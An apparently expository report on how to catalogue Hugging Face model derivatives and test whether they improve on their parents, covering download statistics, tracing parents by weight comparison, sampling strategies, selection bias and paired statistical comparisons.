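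The most downloaded models on Hugging Face are almost entirely different from the most liked. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the summer report, notes that only one model was in the top 25 for both. Programs fetched all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it had only 5,156 likes. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, got more than 13,000 likes in its first month. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and thirteen of them "date from 2022", although some of those are probably older models that Hugging Face dated March 2022.

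Every published figure shows that a few models take most of the downloads, but the figures look impossible to reconcile:

- In the summer report, 1.5 per cent of models, about 44,000, take 99.2 per cent of downloads.
- In Hugging Face's spring report, the top 200 models, or 0.01 per cent, take 49.6 per cent.
- Longpre and colleagues give the same 49.6 per cent to 2,875 models, or 0.15 per cent.
- In a separate Hugging Face analysis, 50 accounts take 80.2 per cent.
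- Another published figure gives 95 per cent of downloads to 0.0015 per cent of models.

The spring figure looks like a misreading. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which came to 2,875 different models. Those models had 49.6 per cent of downloads. The 80.2 per cent figure is for accounts, and a single account can hold thousands of models.

The summer report and Longpre and colleagues differ mainly in how they treat repeated downloads. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, while Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over five years. Most of the 1.55 billion must come from automated systems fetching the same file again and again, and a limit of one download per user per day removes a large part of them. In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues go further and count only downloads of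 models less than a year old. They give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests kept downloading an old Meta model that hardly anyone used.

The 0.0015 per cent figure, however, does not seem to follow from any choice of period or definition. Of 2.96 million models, 0.0015 per cent is 44. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman took the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and found that the top 100 had 53.4 per cent of the group's downloads. The top 44 must have a smaller share than that, and a smaller share still of downloads across the whole site. In the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, the top ten models have about 16 per cent of downloads and the tenth has 0.8 per cent, so the top 44 could have 43 per cent at most. Perhaps someone printed a fraction as a percentage. A fraction of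 0.0015 is 0.15 per cent, or about 4,400 models, which could plausibly take 95 per cent of raw downloads.

The figures for rarely downloaded models are also hard to reconcile. Hugging Face reported in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads, and in August that 85.6 per cent did. The August figure leaves about 426,000 models with 200 or more, but Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 such models a year earlier, using a stricter way of counting. A model's lifetime download total cannot fall, so unless makers deleted hundreds of thousands of fairly popular models, the two reports rely on different counters. The rise from half to 85.6 per cent is therefore not evidence that community work has become more obscure.

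The catalogue should keep every model in the trees it covers and record download counts as a field. A cut-off at 200 downloads suits a study of adoption, but in a catalogue of capability gains it would exclude some 2.5 million models, possibly including the best fine-tune in a tree. Kahana and colleagues found that almost nobody had downloaded the best fine-tune of Qwen2.5-3B.

### Recovering a missing parent

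Makers fill in the parent tag themselves. Many leave it out, some name the wrong model, and a few have a reason to hide where the weights came from. Descriptions are a poor substitute for the tag. Laufer and colleagues compared the text of model records and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, so a program that guessed parents from similar descriptions would tend to pick another fine-tune of the same parent.

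Comparing the weights is far more reliable. If $W_D$ is a weight matrix from the unknown model and $W_P$ the matching one from a possible parent, the relative distance between them is

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert W_D - W_P \rVert}{\lVert W_P \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a typical weight is 0.02 and fine-tuning moved each one by about 0.0002. Then $\delta$ is 0.01. For two models that different organisations trained from scratch, the weights are unrelated, and if they are of similar size $\delta$ is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. With a gap that wide, one matrix is usually enough. The safetensors format, which most makers use, lists where each matrix begins, so a program can fetch a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 32 mebibytes and leave the other 15 gibibytes of an eight-billion-parameter model on the server.

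The difference between the two matrices can also show how the maker produced the derivative. If the maker merged a LoRA adapter into its base model, $W_D - W_P$ equals $BA$ except for rounding, and its rank is no higher than the adapter's. A rank of about 16 in a matrix that could have rank 4,096 is hard to explain any other way. For a suspected merge of two models, the evaluator looks for the proportion $a$ that makes $aW_1 + (1-a)W_2$ closest to $W_D$. If the maker used a plain average, $a$ is 0.5 and the combination matches $W_D$ almost exactly. Models with stacked or repeated layers have a different depth from their parents, so the evaluator has to compare each layer with every layer of the candidate parent.

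Quantized copies are harder to trace to their source, since rounding can move the weights more than fine-tuning did. Suppose fine-tuning moved a typical weight by 0.0002 and rounding then moved it by 0.0016. The copy's squared distance from the original base model is then only about 1.6 per cent greater than its squared distance from the fine-tune it came from. But chance variation over the nearly 17 million entries of one matrix is far smaller than that, so the evaluator can still identify the right source if the fine-tune is among the candidates.

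The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it does not show which came first. Upload dates usually do. Laufer and colleagues also cite work by Sclocchi and colleagues in which models with larger weights overall tended to be higher up the family tree, but this is only a tendency, so evaluators should use it only when dates leave the order unclear. Someone determined to hide a model's origin can defeat the method by reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the matrices look unrelated until the evaluator matches the units up again.

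If the weights are unavailable, as with a criminal service, the evaluator can compare only the models' answers. The evaluator gives both models the same prompts, chosen so that unrelated models often continue them differently, and counts how often the next word matches. Suppose unrelated models agree on 40 per cent of such prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, the expected number of matches is 400, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 15.5$. A pair that agrees 520 times is almost eight standard deviations above that and very probably related. How the two are related is less clear, because a model trained on another model's answers will also agree with it unusually often, even if it shares none of the other's weights and so is not a derivative by the definition used here.

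Both methods need a measured error rate, and a rate that seems low for a single pair may be too high for a search. If a test wrongly links one unrelated pair in 100, comparing a model with 1,000 possible parents will produce about ten false matches. The evaluator can measure the errors on derivatives with well-documented training by hiding the tags and counting the true parents the test misses and the false ones it reports. That sample should include quantized copies and merges in realistic numbers, since a test that is perfect on ordinary fine-tunes may fail on both.

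### How a catalogue goes wrong

The most common error is to count copies as new models. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and Qwen published only 54 of them. If the 151,448 derivatives include these conversions, nearly one in five is a copy in another format. The problem is growing. Repositories that declare the GGUF format increased by 464 per cent in seven months, while those that declare transformers, the standard library for full-precision models, increased by 16 per cent. A rise in the number of derivatives in 2026 may therefore come mostly from people converting the same models.

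Exact duplicates are easy to find by hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so hashing also catches a model that someone re-uploads from a new account. But changing a single byte changes the hash completely, so for near-copies the evaluator has to compare the weights. A $\delta$ of zero in every matrix means that only the packaging differs.

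Deletions introduce a subtler bias. An estimate of progress based on a list made today will miss models that their makers withdrew or the site removed. Regular snapshots solve this from the day they begin. For earlier years, the tags on derivative models can reveal some of the deleted models, because a derivative's tag still includes its parent's name after the parent's page is gone.

Some models never had one. People share files privately or run them on their own servers, and no interface lists those. A rough estimate of what is missing comes from a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 derivatives of some base model, and a search of forum posts turns up 200, of which 160 are in the catalogue. It then covers about 80 per cent, which suggests a total near

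$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 200}{160} = 12{,}500$$

The estimate will be too low if people mostly discuss models that are also easy to find on Hugging Face, and they probably do.

The number of accounts or uploads is no longer a reliable measure of how many people are at work, because an uploader may not be a person. According to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. These include datasets and small applications as well as models.

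### What to record

A usable entry for a model needs only about ten fields:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Identity | Account, model name and the identifier of the exact version |
| Files | Hash, format, numerical precision and number of parameters |
| Dates | The site's creation date and the date of first sighting |
| Kind | Fine-tune, LoRA adapter, merge, quantization or layer change |
| Parents | The parent the maker names, the parent the evaluator confirmed, and how |
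| Teachers | Any model whose answers went into the training data |
| Maker | Type of maker on the release date, and whether an agent made the upload |
| Attention | Downloads and likes, with the date, the period and the counting rule |
| Claims | The maker's scores and the harness, if stated |
| Status | Available, restricted, deleted, or a copy of another entry |

The exact version matters because a maker can replace a model's files without changing its name, and the weights tested in March may no longer be available in June. Hugging Face gives every change its own identifier, so an evaluator can download the older files for as long as the maker keeps them.

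Each entry also needs a dated copy of the model's page and record. Makers rewrite their descriptions, sometimes after criticism, and the copy may become the only evidence of what they first claimed. In the dataset that Laufer and colleagues collected, a page and its record take up about five kilobytes, so the entire Qwen tree would fit in about one gigabyte. Weights need far more space. A thousand uncompressed models with eight billion parameters each take up about 15 tebibytes, so most evaluators will have to save only the weights of models they intend to test.

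Techniques need their own entries, because one method can appear in hundreds of models or in none. Each entry should give the earliest dated description of the method, the code change that made it usable, the models it works on, the extra computation it needs, its makers' evidence that it works, and links to each site that holds part of the project. For a sampling method such as min-p, the entry should also say when each program for running models added it, since that is when the program's users could first apply it.

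## Choosing which models to test

A catalogue may list more than a hundred thousand derivatives of a single model family, and an evaluator has the compute to test only a small part of them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which introduces a dataset for comparing programs that pick a model for each question, tested 20 models of about seven billion parameters on 11,480 questions each. This took 1,000 GPU-hours on A800 graphics cards, or 50 per model, at about 3,200 tokens per question.

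Shorter tests take far less compute. Kahana and colleagues asked 2,500 questions and cut answers off early, so a model could write at most 587,000 tokens. At the same speed, that takes about 50 minutes, or a little over an hour and a half for the two prompts they tried on each model. A budget of 5,000 GPU-hours would cover about 100 long tests or 3,000 short ones. Either number is small compared with the 22,177 language models with seven billion parameters that *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) counted on Hugging Face in January 2024, when the site was much smaller than it is now.

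### Popularity, chance and groups

The easiest rule is to test the most popular models, so that the results describe what people use. Zhang and colleagues chose most of their newly tested models by number of likes, after dropping those that their harness could not run. In the tree of Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's own base and chat versions account for over 80 per cent of downloads, so testing those two covers most of the use. But a sample chosen by popularity cannot show what other makers have achieved, because most people never consider anything but the official versions.

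A random sample gives an unbiased picture of the whole tree, including the share of derivatives that beat their parents. It is also better at finding strong models than it might seem. If an evaluator draws $n$ models, the chance of including at least one from the top 1 per cent is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

A random sample of 100 models has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 1 per cent, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance, however large the tree. But in a tree of 20,000 models, a 95 per cent chance of drawing one of the top ten takes about 5,200 tests. Most of those tests would go to weak models. The average model that Kahana and colleagues tested in the Qwen2.5-3B tree scored 58.8 per cent overall, almost 13 points below the best popular version.

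Stratified sampling divides the tree into groups, such as fine-tunes and adapters, and samples each one separately. To estimate an average score, evaluators should make the number of tests in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a tree has 9,000 adapters with a standard deviation of 5 points and 1,000 fine-tunes with a standard deviation of 15. The products are 45,000 and 15,000, so out of 400 tests, 300 should go to adapters and 100 to fine-tunes. A simple random sample of 400 models would include only about 40 fine-tunes.

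Evaluators can also group models by their branch of the tree. The best programming models in the Qwen2.5-7B tree descend from Alibaba's official coding model, so an evaluator interested in programming should sample that branch heavily. Kahana and colleagues found the best models in the other trees scattered across branches, with no branch worth sampling more heavily.

From each tree they sampled the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random ones, then did the same for adapters where enough existed. Any average from such a sample needs weights. In a tree with 5,000 fine-tunes, each random model should count 47 times as much as a popular one, because the 100 random models represent the 4,700 outside the top 300.

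### The search for hidden gems

Kahana and colleagues wanted to know whether users had already found the best models. If so, no little-used derivative should beat the popular ones. They call a model a "hidden gem" if it meets three conditions:

- It is outside the top 1 per cent of its tree by downloads.
- It is in the top 1 per cent by score.
- Its score is higher than that of every model in the top 1 per cent by downloads.

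The definition of "hidden" is loose. The top 1 per cent of the 479 tested models is about five models, so the sixth most downloaded could count as hidden.

The study covered four trees. Many of the selected models would not download or run, some because weights were missing and others because they were too old for current software. Of the 1,600 fine-tunes selected, 1,208 worked, and 818 adapters brought the total to 2,026 models. Evaluators should expect similar losses and select about a third more models than they need.

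The 2,500 questions came from RouterBench and were meant to be split equally among five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and MBPP (short Python programs). The table gives the score of the best popular version, then the score of the best hidden gem.

| Tree | ARC | WinoGrande | MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
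| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.3 → 84.1 | 66.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 67.8 | 68.6 → 73.3 | 83.5 → 89.0 | 71.6 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.0 → 91.1 | 67.1 → 72.5 | 71.3 → 73.9 | 80.9 → 82.1 | 89.7 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 81.8 | 56.4 → 66.9 | 56.6 → 66.2 | 47.0 → 58.8 | 40.6 → 80.7 | 55.6 → 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 → 86.0 | 59.7 → 67.1 | 64.1 → 71.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 96.0 | 71.3 → 74.7 |

The winner was chosen separately for each of the 24 combinations, so the gains in a row may come from different models. The overall column comes closest to showing how much a single model improved across all tasks, and its gains range from 14.0 points for Mistral 7B to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and its official versions were weak at maths, which probably left more room for later versions to improve.

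Reading the models' pages would not have identified most of these 24 winners. Nineteen had no performance figures, and three reported results only for South-East Asian languages. The remaining two had relevant documentation, though counting one of them is generous, because its maker reported scores for writing Fortran and the test was in Python. The other is the Llama maths model, which Nvidia made.

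### What the scores measure

The jump from 83.2 to 96.0 is the study's most striking result, but it isn't a community gain, because the model is Nvidia's. The jump of 12.8 points is also larger than the 7.2 points Nvidia itself reports. The model's page, *OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B*, gives 91.7 per cent on GSM8K, against 84.5 for Meta's chat version.

A likely reason is that the study used questions meant for training. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K with about 7,500 training problems and a separate test set of 1,319. But the copy of RouterBench described in *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) has 7,450 GSM8K questions, so at least 82 per cent of them must be training problems, and probably nearly all are. Nvidia built its model's training data partly from the GSM8K training problems, which is normal practice, so the model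 had probably seen many of the questions or close variants of them.

This could affect any fine-tune in the maths column whose maker used GSM8K's training set, including the Mistral winner. A 40-point gain is too large to dismiss for this reason, but its size is uncertain until someone repeats the test on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set.

The limits on answer length are a separate problem. Kahana and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens for maths and programming, and to only 50 for multiple-choice questions. A model that can solve 95 per cent of the maths problems but runs past the limit on three in ten scores about 67 per cent. Similarly, a model that explains itself before choosing an option can reach the 50-token limit before it gives its choice. Some winners may therefore have ranked highly because their answers were short.

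Keeping the better score from two prompts adds a smaller distortion. Suppose both prompts work equally well and each score has a random error of 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the better of the two would be about 0.9 points too high on average. Both prompts use the same questions, so their errors are related and the real figure is lower. The popular versions get the same benefit, but a tree of 479 models now has 958 chances of a lucky score.

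### The luck of the winner

A test of 500 questions gives only an estimate of how often a model would be right on all questions of that kind. If the true share is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error in percentage points is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 85 per cent of questions correctly, the standard error of its score on a 500-question test is 1.6 points. An error of that size matters little when the evaluator chose the model in advance. It matters more when the evaluator picks the highest scorer out of hundreds, because the top score usually reflects some luck as well as ability.

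Suppose 480 models are all equally good and their errors are independent. The largest of the 480 errors is on average about 3.0 standard errors, so the top-scoring model would appear to be 4.8 points better than the rest. On a second test, it would on average score no better than the others.

Real trees are less misleading than this, partly because most derivatives are too weak to win however lucky they are. Kahana and colleagues found that the vast majority scored more than 10 points below the best. If only 20 of the 480 are in contention, the largest error averages 1.9 standard errors, and luck adds about 3.0 points.

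The other reason is that every model answered the same questions. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together and favours no one. For two equally good models, what matters is the share $d$ of questions that only one of them gets right, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Two unrelated models that are each right 85 per cent of the time would disagree on 25.5 per cent of the questions, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Fine-tunes of the same base model make many of the same mistakes. If they disagree on 10 per cent of the questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the winner's expected gain from luck falls from 3.0 points to about 1.9.

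We can check the 24 gains against both figures, allowing for the larger errors at lower scores. Eleven are bigger than luck alone would produce on average, even if every model in the tree were equally good. These are all six Mistral gains, four of the Llama gains (everything except science and programming), and maths for Qwen2.5-3B. For the maths gains, this rules out only luck, and the training questions remain a problem. Another four gains, of about 5 points each, are probably real but smaller than they look: science and programming for Qwen2.5-3B, WinoGrande for Qwen2.5-7B, and science for Llama.

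Luck could explain most of the remaining nine gains, which are all 3.2 points or less. The programming gains are especially uncertain because the sample was probably smaller than 500 tasks. Agrawal and Gupta count only 370 MBPP tasks in their filtered copy of RouterBench.

The overall gain for Qwen2.5-7B is the weakest result. The best popular version ranks 30th in its tree, and the 29 models above it lead by at most 0.8 points. The standard error of an overall score is also about 0.8 points, so the order of those 29 is largely chance. The top model's name includes ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Training on that game may have made it the best overall of 650 models, but chance is a more plausible explanation.

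The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that played no part in choosing it. The second score has no selection bias because the evaluator chose the model before seeing that score. The parent model has to answer the same new questions so that the difference between the two scores measures uplift. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10 per cent of questions, reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,000 new questions, which is more than the whole GSM8K test set. Retesting the top ten models is worthwhile in case the best one did not come first, but the evaluator should not report the highest of the ten new scores as unbiased, because the largest of ten errors still averages 1.5 standard errors.

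### Searching with fewer questions

An evaluator who only wants to find the best model can reject a bad one after a few dozen questions, rather than asking every model 2,500. One way to do this is sequential halving, a general method for finding the best of many options. It gives every candidate a short test, drops the worse half, gives the rest a longer test, and repeats until one is left.

Kahana and colleagues made two changes. In each round, all the remaining models answer the same questions, which makes comparisons less noisy for the reason given above. They also made the first cut much harsher. The first round uses 60 per cent of the budget and keeps exactly 100 models, about a fifth of an average tree.

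The table applies their schedule for 50 questions per model to the 479 models of the Qwen2.5-3B tree. It assumes that half the models drop out in each later round and that survivors keep their earlier answers.

| Round | Models tested | Questions answered by each so far | New answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 30 | 14,370 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 25 | 300 | 3,750 |
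| 5 | 12 | 600 | 3,600 |

After the fifth round, the search returns the model with the highest score. It uses 29,970 answers in total, compared with almost 1.2 million for testing every model in full. The search therefore averages about 63 answers per model, but the stated budget is 50. Either the later rounds drop more than half of the models, or the search uses more answers than the stated budget.

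They ran the search 100 times on each tree. With 50 questions per model, it returned a model with an average rank of 3.5 in the Qwen2.5-3B tree, compared with 41.0 for ordinary sequential halving on the same budget. The average ranks were 3.6 and 29.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.6 and 7.7 for Mistral, and 3.0 and 29.9 for Llama. Most of the improvement came from the harsh first cut. Shared questions made little difference with ten questions per model and helped modestly with 50, improving the average rank in the Llama tree, for example, from 6.5 to 3.0.

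The models found this way beat the best popular versions by about 4.5 points on average. Most of that margin comes from the Mistral tree, and the average for the other three trees is 1.4 points.

These ranks are surprisingly good for so few questions. In the Qwen2.5-3B tree, about 55 models lie between the best popular version at 71.6 and the winner at 73.2. If two of them disagree on 10 per cent of questions, the standard error of the difference after 600 questions is 1.3 points, nearly as large as the 1.6-point range containing all 55. The search was also judged by scores on the same 2,500 questions it drew from, so its results include any luck the winner had on those questions. Evaluators should try the method on a tree they have already tested in full before they rely on it for others.

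At the speed of *LLMRouterBench*, 50 short answers take about a minute, but downloading a 15-gibibyte model over a gigabit connection takes more than two minutes. Asking one-fiftieth as many questions therefore makes the work only about 16 times faster. Adapters are faster to search because the evaluator can keep the base model loaded and swap only the small adapter files. A live search that tries both prompts needs twice as many answers.

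Another weakness of searching for the highest score is that it finds cheats first. Zhang and colleagues found a derivative of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name that scored 83 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 48 per cent on competition maths. The next best derivatives of the same base model scored 36 and 8 per cent. They did not investigate the cause, but note that other makers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from leaked questions or from tuning to one benchmark.

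### Spreading tests across base models

Zhang and colleagues deal with a different sampling problem. They want to estimate the capability boundary, which for a given amount of training compute is the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed. They therefore need models from many trees, large and small, and must decide how many tests to run at each size.

They chose the top 2 per cent rather than the single best model because the best score depends on how many people tried. Suppose the derivatives of two base models have the same average score and the same standard deviation of 5 points, but one base model has 100 derivatives and the other has 5,000. The best of the 100 will be about 12.5 points above average, and the best of the 5,000 about 18.4. The larger group looks almost 6 points better, although its makers are no more skilled. The cutoff for the top 2 per cent is about 10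 points above average in both groups.

Their sampling algorithm needs only two facts about each model before testing: the training compute of its base model and its number of parameters, which stands for the cost of a test. It starts with up to four models, two at the extremes of compute and two near the middle of the range where scores rise fastest, and uses them to fit a rough S-shaped curve. It then gives every untested model a priority:

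$$\text{priority} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{info}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{bal}}}{c}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{info}}$ is the amount by which testing the model would reduce the average uncertainty of the curve, $\Delta_{\text{bal}}$ is a bonus for ranges of compute with few tested models, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus, and $c$ is the number of parameters. The algorithm adds the model with the highest priority, recalculates the priorities, and repeats until the budget runs out.

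The bonus for testing another model in a range is the increase in the logarithm of the number of models tested there, so it shrinks quickly as the range fills up. A second model adds 0.69, and a twenty-first adds only 0.05. Dividing by $c$ favours small models, since one test of a 70-billion-parameter model uses as much of the budget as ten tests of 7-billion-parameter models.

To check the method, they fitted curves to the selected models from one period and compared them with the scores of models from the next. With about 20 per cent of the full budget, the curves were nearly as accurate as those fitted to every model. On two of the six benchmarks, which test graduate-level science and reasoning about long stories, 5 per cent was enough. The budget is measured in total parameters, so 20 per cent of it can cover well over 20 per cent of the models if the selected ones are small.

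The algorithm cannot choose between fine-tunes of the same base model, because they have the same training compute and size and so get the same priority. It can allocate 60 tests to derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and 40 to derivatives of Qwen2.5-3B, but the evaluator still needs to pick the models within each group at random. If the evaluator picks by popularity instead, the curve will describe the best of the popular models.

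### Dividing a budget

These methods work best together, because the random sample shows what is typical, the search finds candidates for the best model, and the retest removes the luck from their scores. The table shows how to divide most of 5,000 GPU-hours among the methods for four trees of seven- or eight-billion-parameter models, assuming the speeds and download times used above.

| Step | Models | Questions for each | GPU-hours |
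|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, with both prompts | 1,200 | 2,500 | 1,900 |
| Search, with both prompts | 20,000 | 50 on average | 1,300 |
| Retest with long answers allowed | 80 | 2,000 new ones | 700 |

The 300 random models in each tree have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 1 per cent, so they provide a check on the search. If the best model the search finds is worse than the best in the random sample, the first cut was probably too strict. The retest covers the ten leading models in each tree and their direct parents. About 1,100 GPU-hours remain for files that fail to load and for repeating the first cut with a longer answer limit, so that models that reason at length have a chance to pass.

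## Checking that a higher score is a real improvement

A derivative that wins a search may owe its lead to a fault in the test, to chance, or to having seen the questions in training. An evaluator can check for all of these in five steps:

1. Run the parent and reproduce its published score.
2. Run the derivative on the same questions with the same settings.
3. Compare the two models question by question.
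4. Repeat the comparison on fresh or private questions.
5. Test abilities that the maker did not aim at, to find losses.

### Reproducing the parent's score

In 2023 Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that it tested itself. Users soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face explained in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that the scoring code caused the difference. Three scoring programs were in use, all with the same four-option questions.

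The benchmark's original code compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most likely one as the model's answer. Stanford's HELM lets the model produce any token, so a model gets the question wrong if its most likely next token is something else, such as "Zygote", even if the right letter is more likely than the other three. The leaderboard used a harness by the non-profit EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text.

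| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by 7.8 points under the original code and loses to it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's harness. Someone could have uploaded an unchanged copy of LLaMA 65B, scored it with the original code, compared the result with the leaderboard and announced a gain of almost 15 points. The harness has since changed to match the original code, so an evaluator needs its exact version as well as its name to identify a test.

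If the parent model's score on the full test differs from the published score by more than a point or two, the evaluator should find out why before testing the derivative. A correct score for the parent does not guarantee a correct score for the derivative, because many faults affect only one of the two models.

The chat template is a common cause of misleading score differences. Chat models are trained on text with certain markers around the user's message and the model's answer. Without these markers, a model may continue the question instead of answering it, or never stop generating text. Fine-tunes often use a different template from their parent, so giving both models the same text can put one at a disadvantage. Each model should get the same question in its own template.

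Rules for ending an answer can distort scores even more. In the leaderboard's first version, the GSM8K test stopped a model as soon as it wrote a colon, so a model that began with "Let's work through this:" never reached the arithmetic. Several models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01.AI, scored zero for this reason and later did well on much harder maths. A fine-tune that had only stopped using colons would have appeared much better at maths. Limits on answer length similarly penalise wordy models.

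Differences in quantization can also look like the effect of training. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares compressed copies of three models on Polish-language tasks that involve using software tools. Out of 67 tasks, the 8-bit copy of an 11-billion-parameter model completed 54, the 4-bit copy 36 and the 3-bit copy 48. An evaluator who compared a 4-bit fine-tune with its 8-bit parent could have blamed the training for a 27-percentage-point loss. Lower precision alone can't explain that loss, since the 3-bit copy did better than the 4-bit one. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit to 3-bit copies performed about equally well, and only the 2-bit copy collapsed. Evaluators therefore need to test both models at the same precision, but that may not be enough, and a surprising result needs to be checked on a second copy made with different software.

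Identical model files can give different answers because computers round numbers as they add them. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many requests the program handles together (the batch size). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such differences changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9 per cent. The two models being compared should therefore run on the same type of machine with the same software and batch size.

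Some uploads are broken. The maker may have left out a file, or included a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) that doesn't match the weights. The model usually loads without an error and then scores close to chance on everything, which is 25 per cent on a four-option test. If the parent model's upload is broken, every model derived from the parent appears to have improved.

Most of these faults are easy to see in the models' outputs. It helps to read about thirty from each model, count how many hit the length limit and how many contain no answer the script could extract, and compute their average length. If any of these figures differs sharply between parent and derivative, the score difference may have little to do with ability.

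### Comparing question by question

Suppose a parent model and its derivative answer the same 500 questions. The parent gets 300 right and the derivative gets 320. The derivative answers 40 questions correctly that the parent got wrong, and misses 20 that the parent got right. On the other 440, either both are right or both are wrong.

If $g$ is the number of questions gained, $l$ the number lost and $N$ the total, the uplift in percentage points and its standard error are

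$$U = 100\,\frac{g-l}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{100}{N}\sqrt{(g+l)-\frac{(g-l)^2}{N}}$$

Here $U$ is 4 points, and the standard error is $100\sqrt{60-0.8}/500$, or about 1.5 points. The 95 per cent range is roughly 1 to 7 points.

Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.1 points, and the same uplift would look like noise. Kübler and colleagues point out that this mistake is easy to make because standard harnesses print a separate error for each model. They estimate that the mistake makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large in a typical comparison of a model with a compressed copy.

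An exact test, introduced by the psychologist Quinn McNemar in 1947, can also be used. If the two models were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of 40 or more heads in 60 tosses is 0.7 per cent, or 1.3 per cent if the test also counts an equally large loss. Because the 440 agreements don't affect the result, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions on which the models are unlikely to differ. They cut a large knowledge test almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. Their tests could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3 points, which takes about 30,000 questions if the two models disagree on one in ten.

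The evaluator can conclude that the derivative is probably better than its parent at questions like these in this harness, though the difference could be small. For the reasons given in the previous section, even that conclusion is too strong if the evaluator picked the derivative because of its score on the same 500 questions. The calculation would also give the same result whether the derivative had learned to solve such problems or had memorised forty answers.

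#### Noise in the answers

A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Running the parent twice and comparing the runs shows how much of the disagreement comes from sampling. If the two runs disagree on 50 of the 500 questions, most of the 60 disagreements in the example are probably noise. The standard error already accounts for this noise, but averaging several answers to each question makes the estimate more precise.

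*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks. A difference between two typical models on this test has to be about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, 8 points with a paired comparison, and 2 to 4 points if the evaluator also averages many answers per task. On a set of 500 maths problems, the noise from the choice of questions was usually less than half the noise from the answers. If it were exactly half in the example above, averaging five answers per question would reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to about 0.9.

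Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Ten questions about one story contain less information than ten about different stories, so questions that share a passage or a template need extra care. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons that treat each such group of questions as a unit.

Prompt wording is another source of error, and most reported figures don't account for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that were true of the example, the real standard error would be 2.6 to 3.9 points, and a 4-point uplift would not be convincing. Repeating the comparison with three or four differently worded prompts is an easy way to check how much the wording affects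 the result.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Most community models with an independent score got it from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face ran the tests on idle machines in its research cluster. The first version scored about 7,400 models in roughly a year. Its test questions were public, so model makers could read them.

From late 2023, merging made it very easy to compete. In a discussion called *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, people who had worked on full fine-tunes complained that others merged their models and promptly ranked above them. One tester described makers who released three versions within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point, and found that the resulting models were worse at tasks such as storytelling. Merges of Mistral 7B ranked above models ten times their size. Hugging Face refused to create a separate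 leaderboard because some merges were good, but it added a tag identifying merges.

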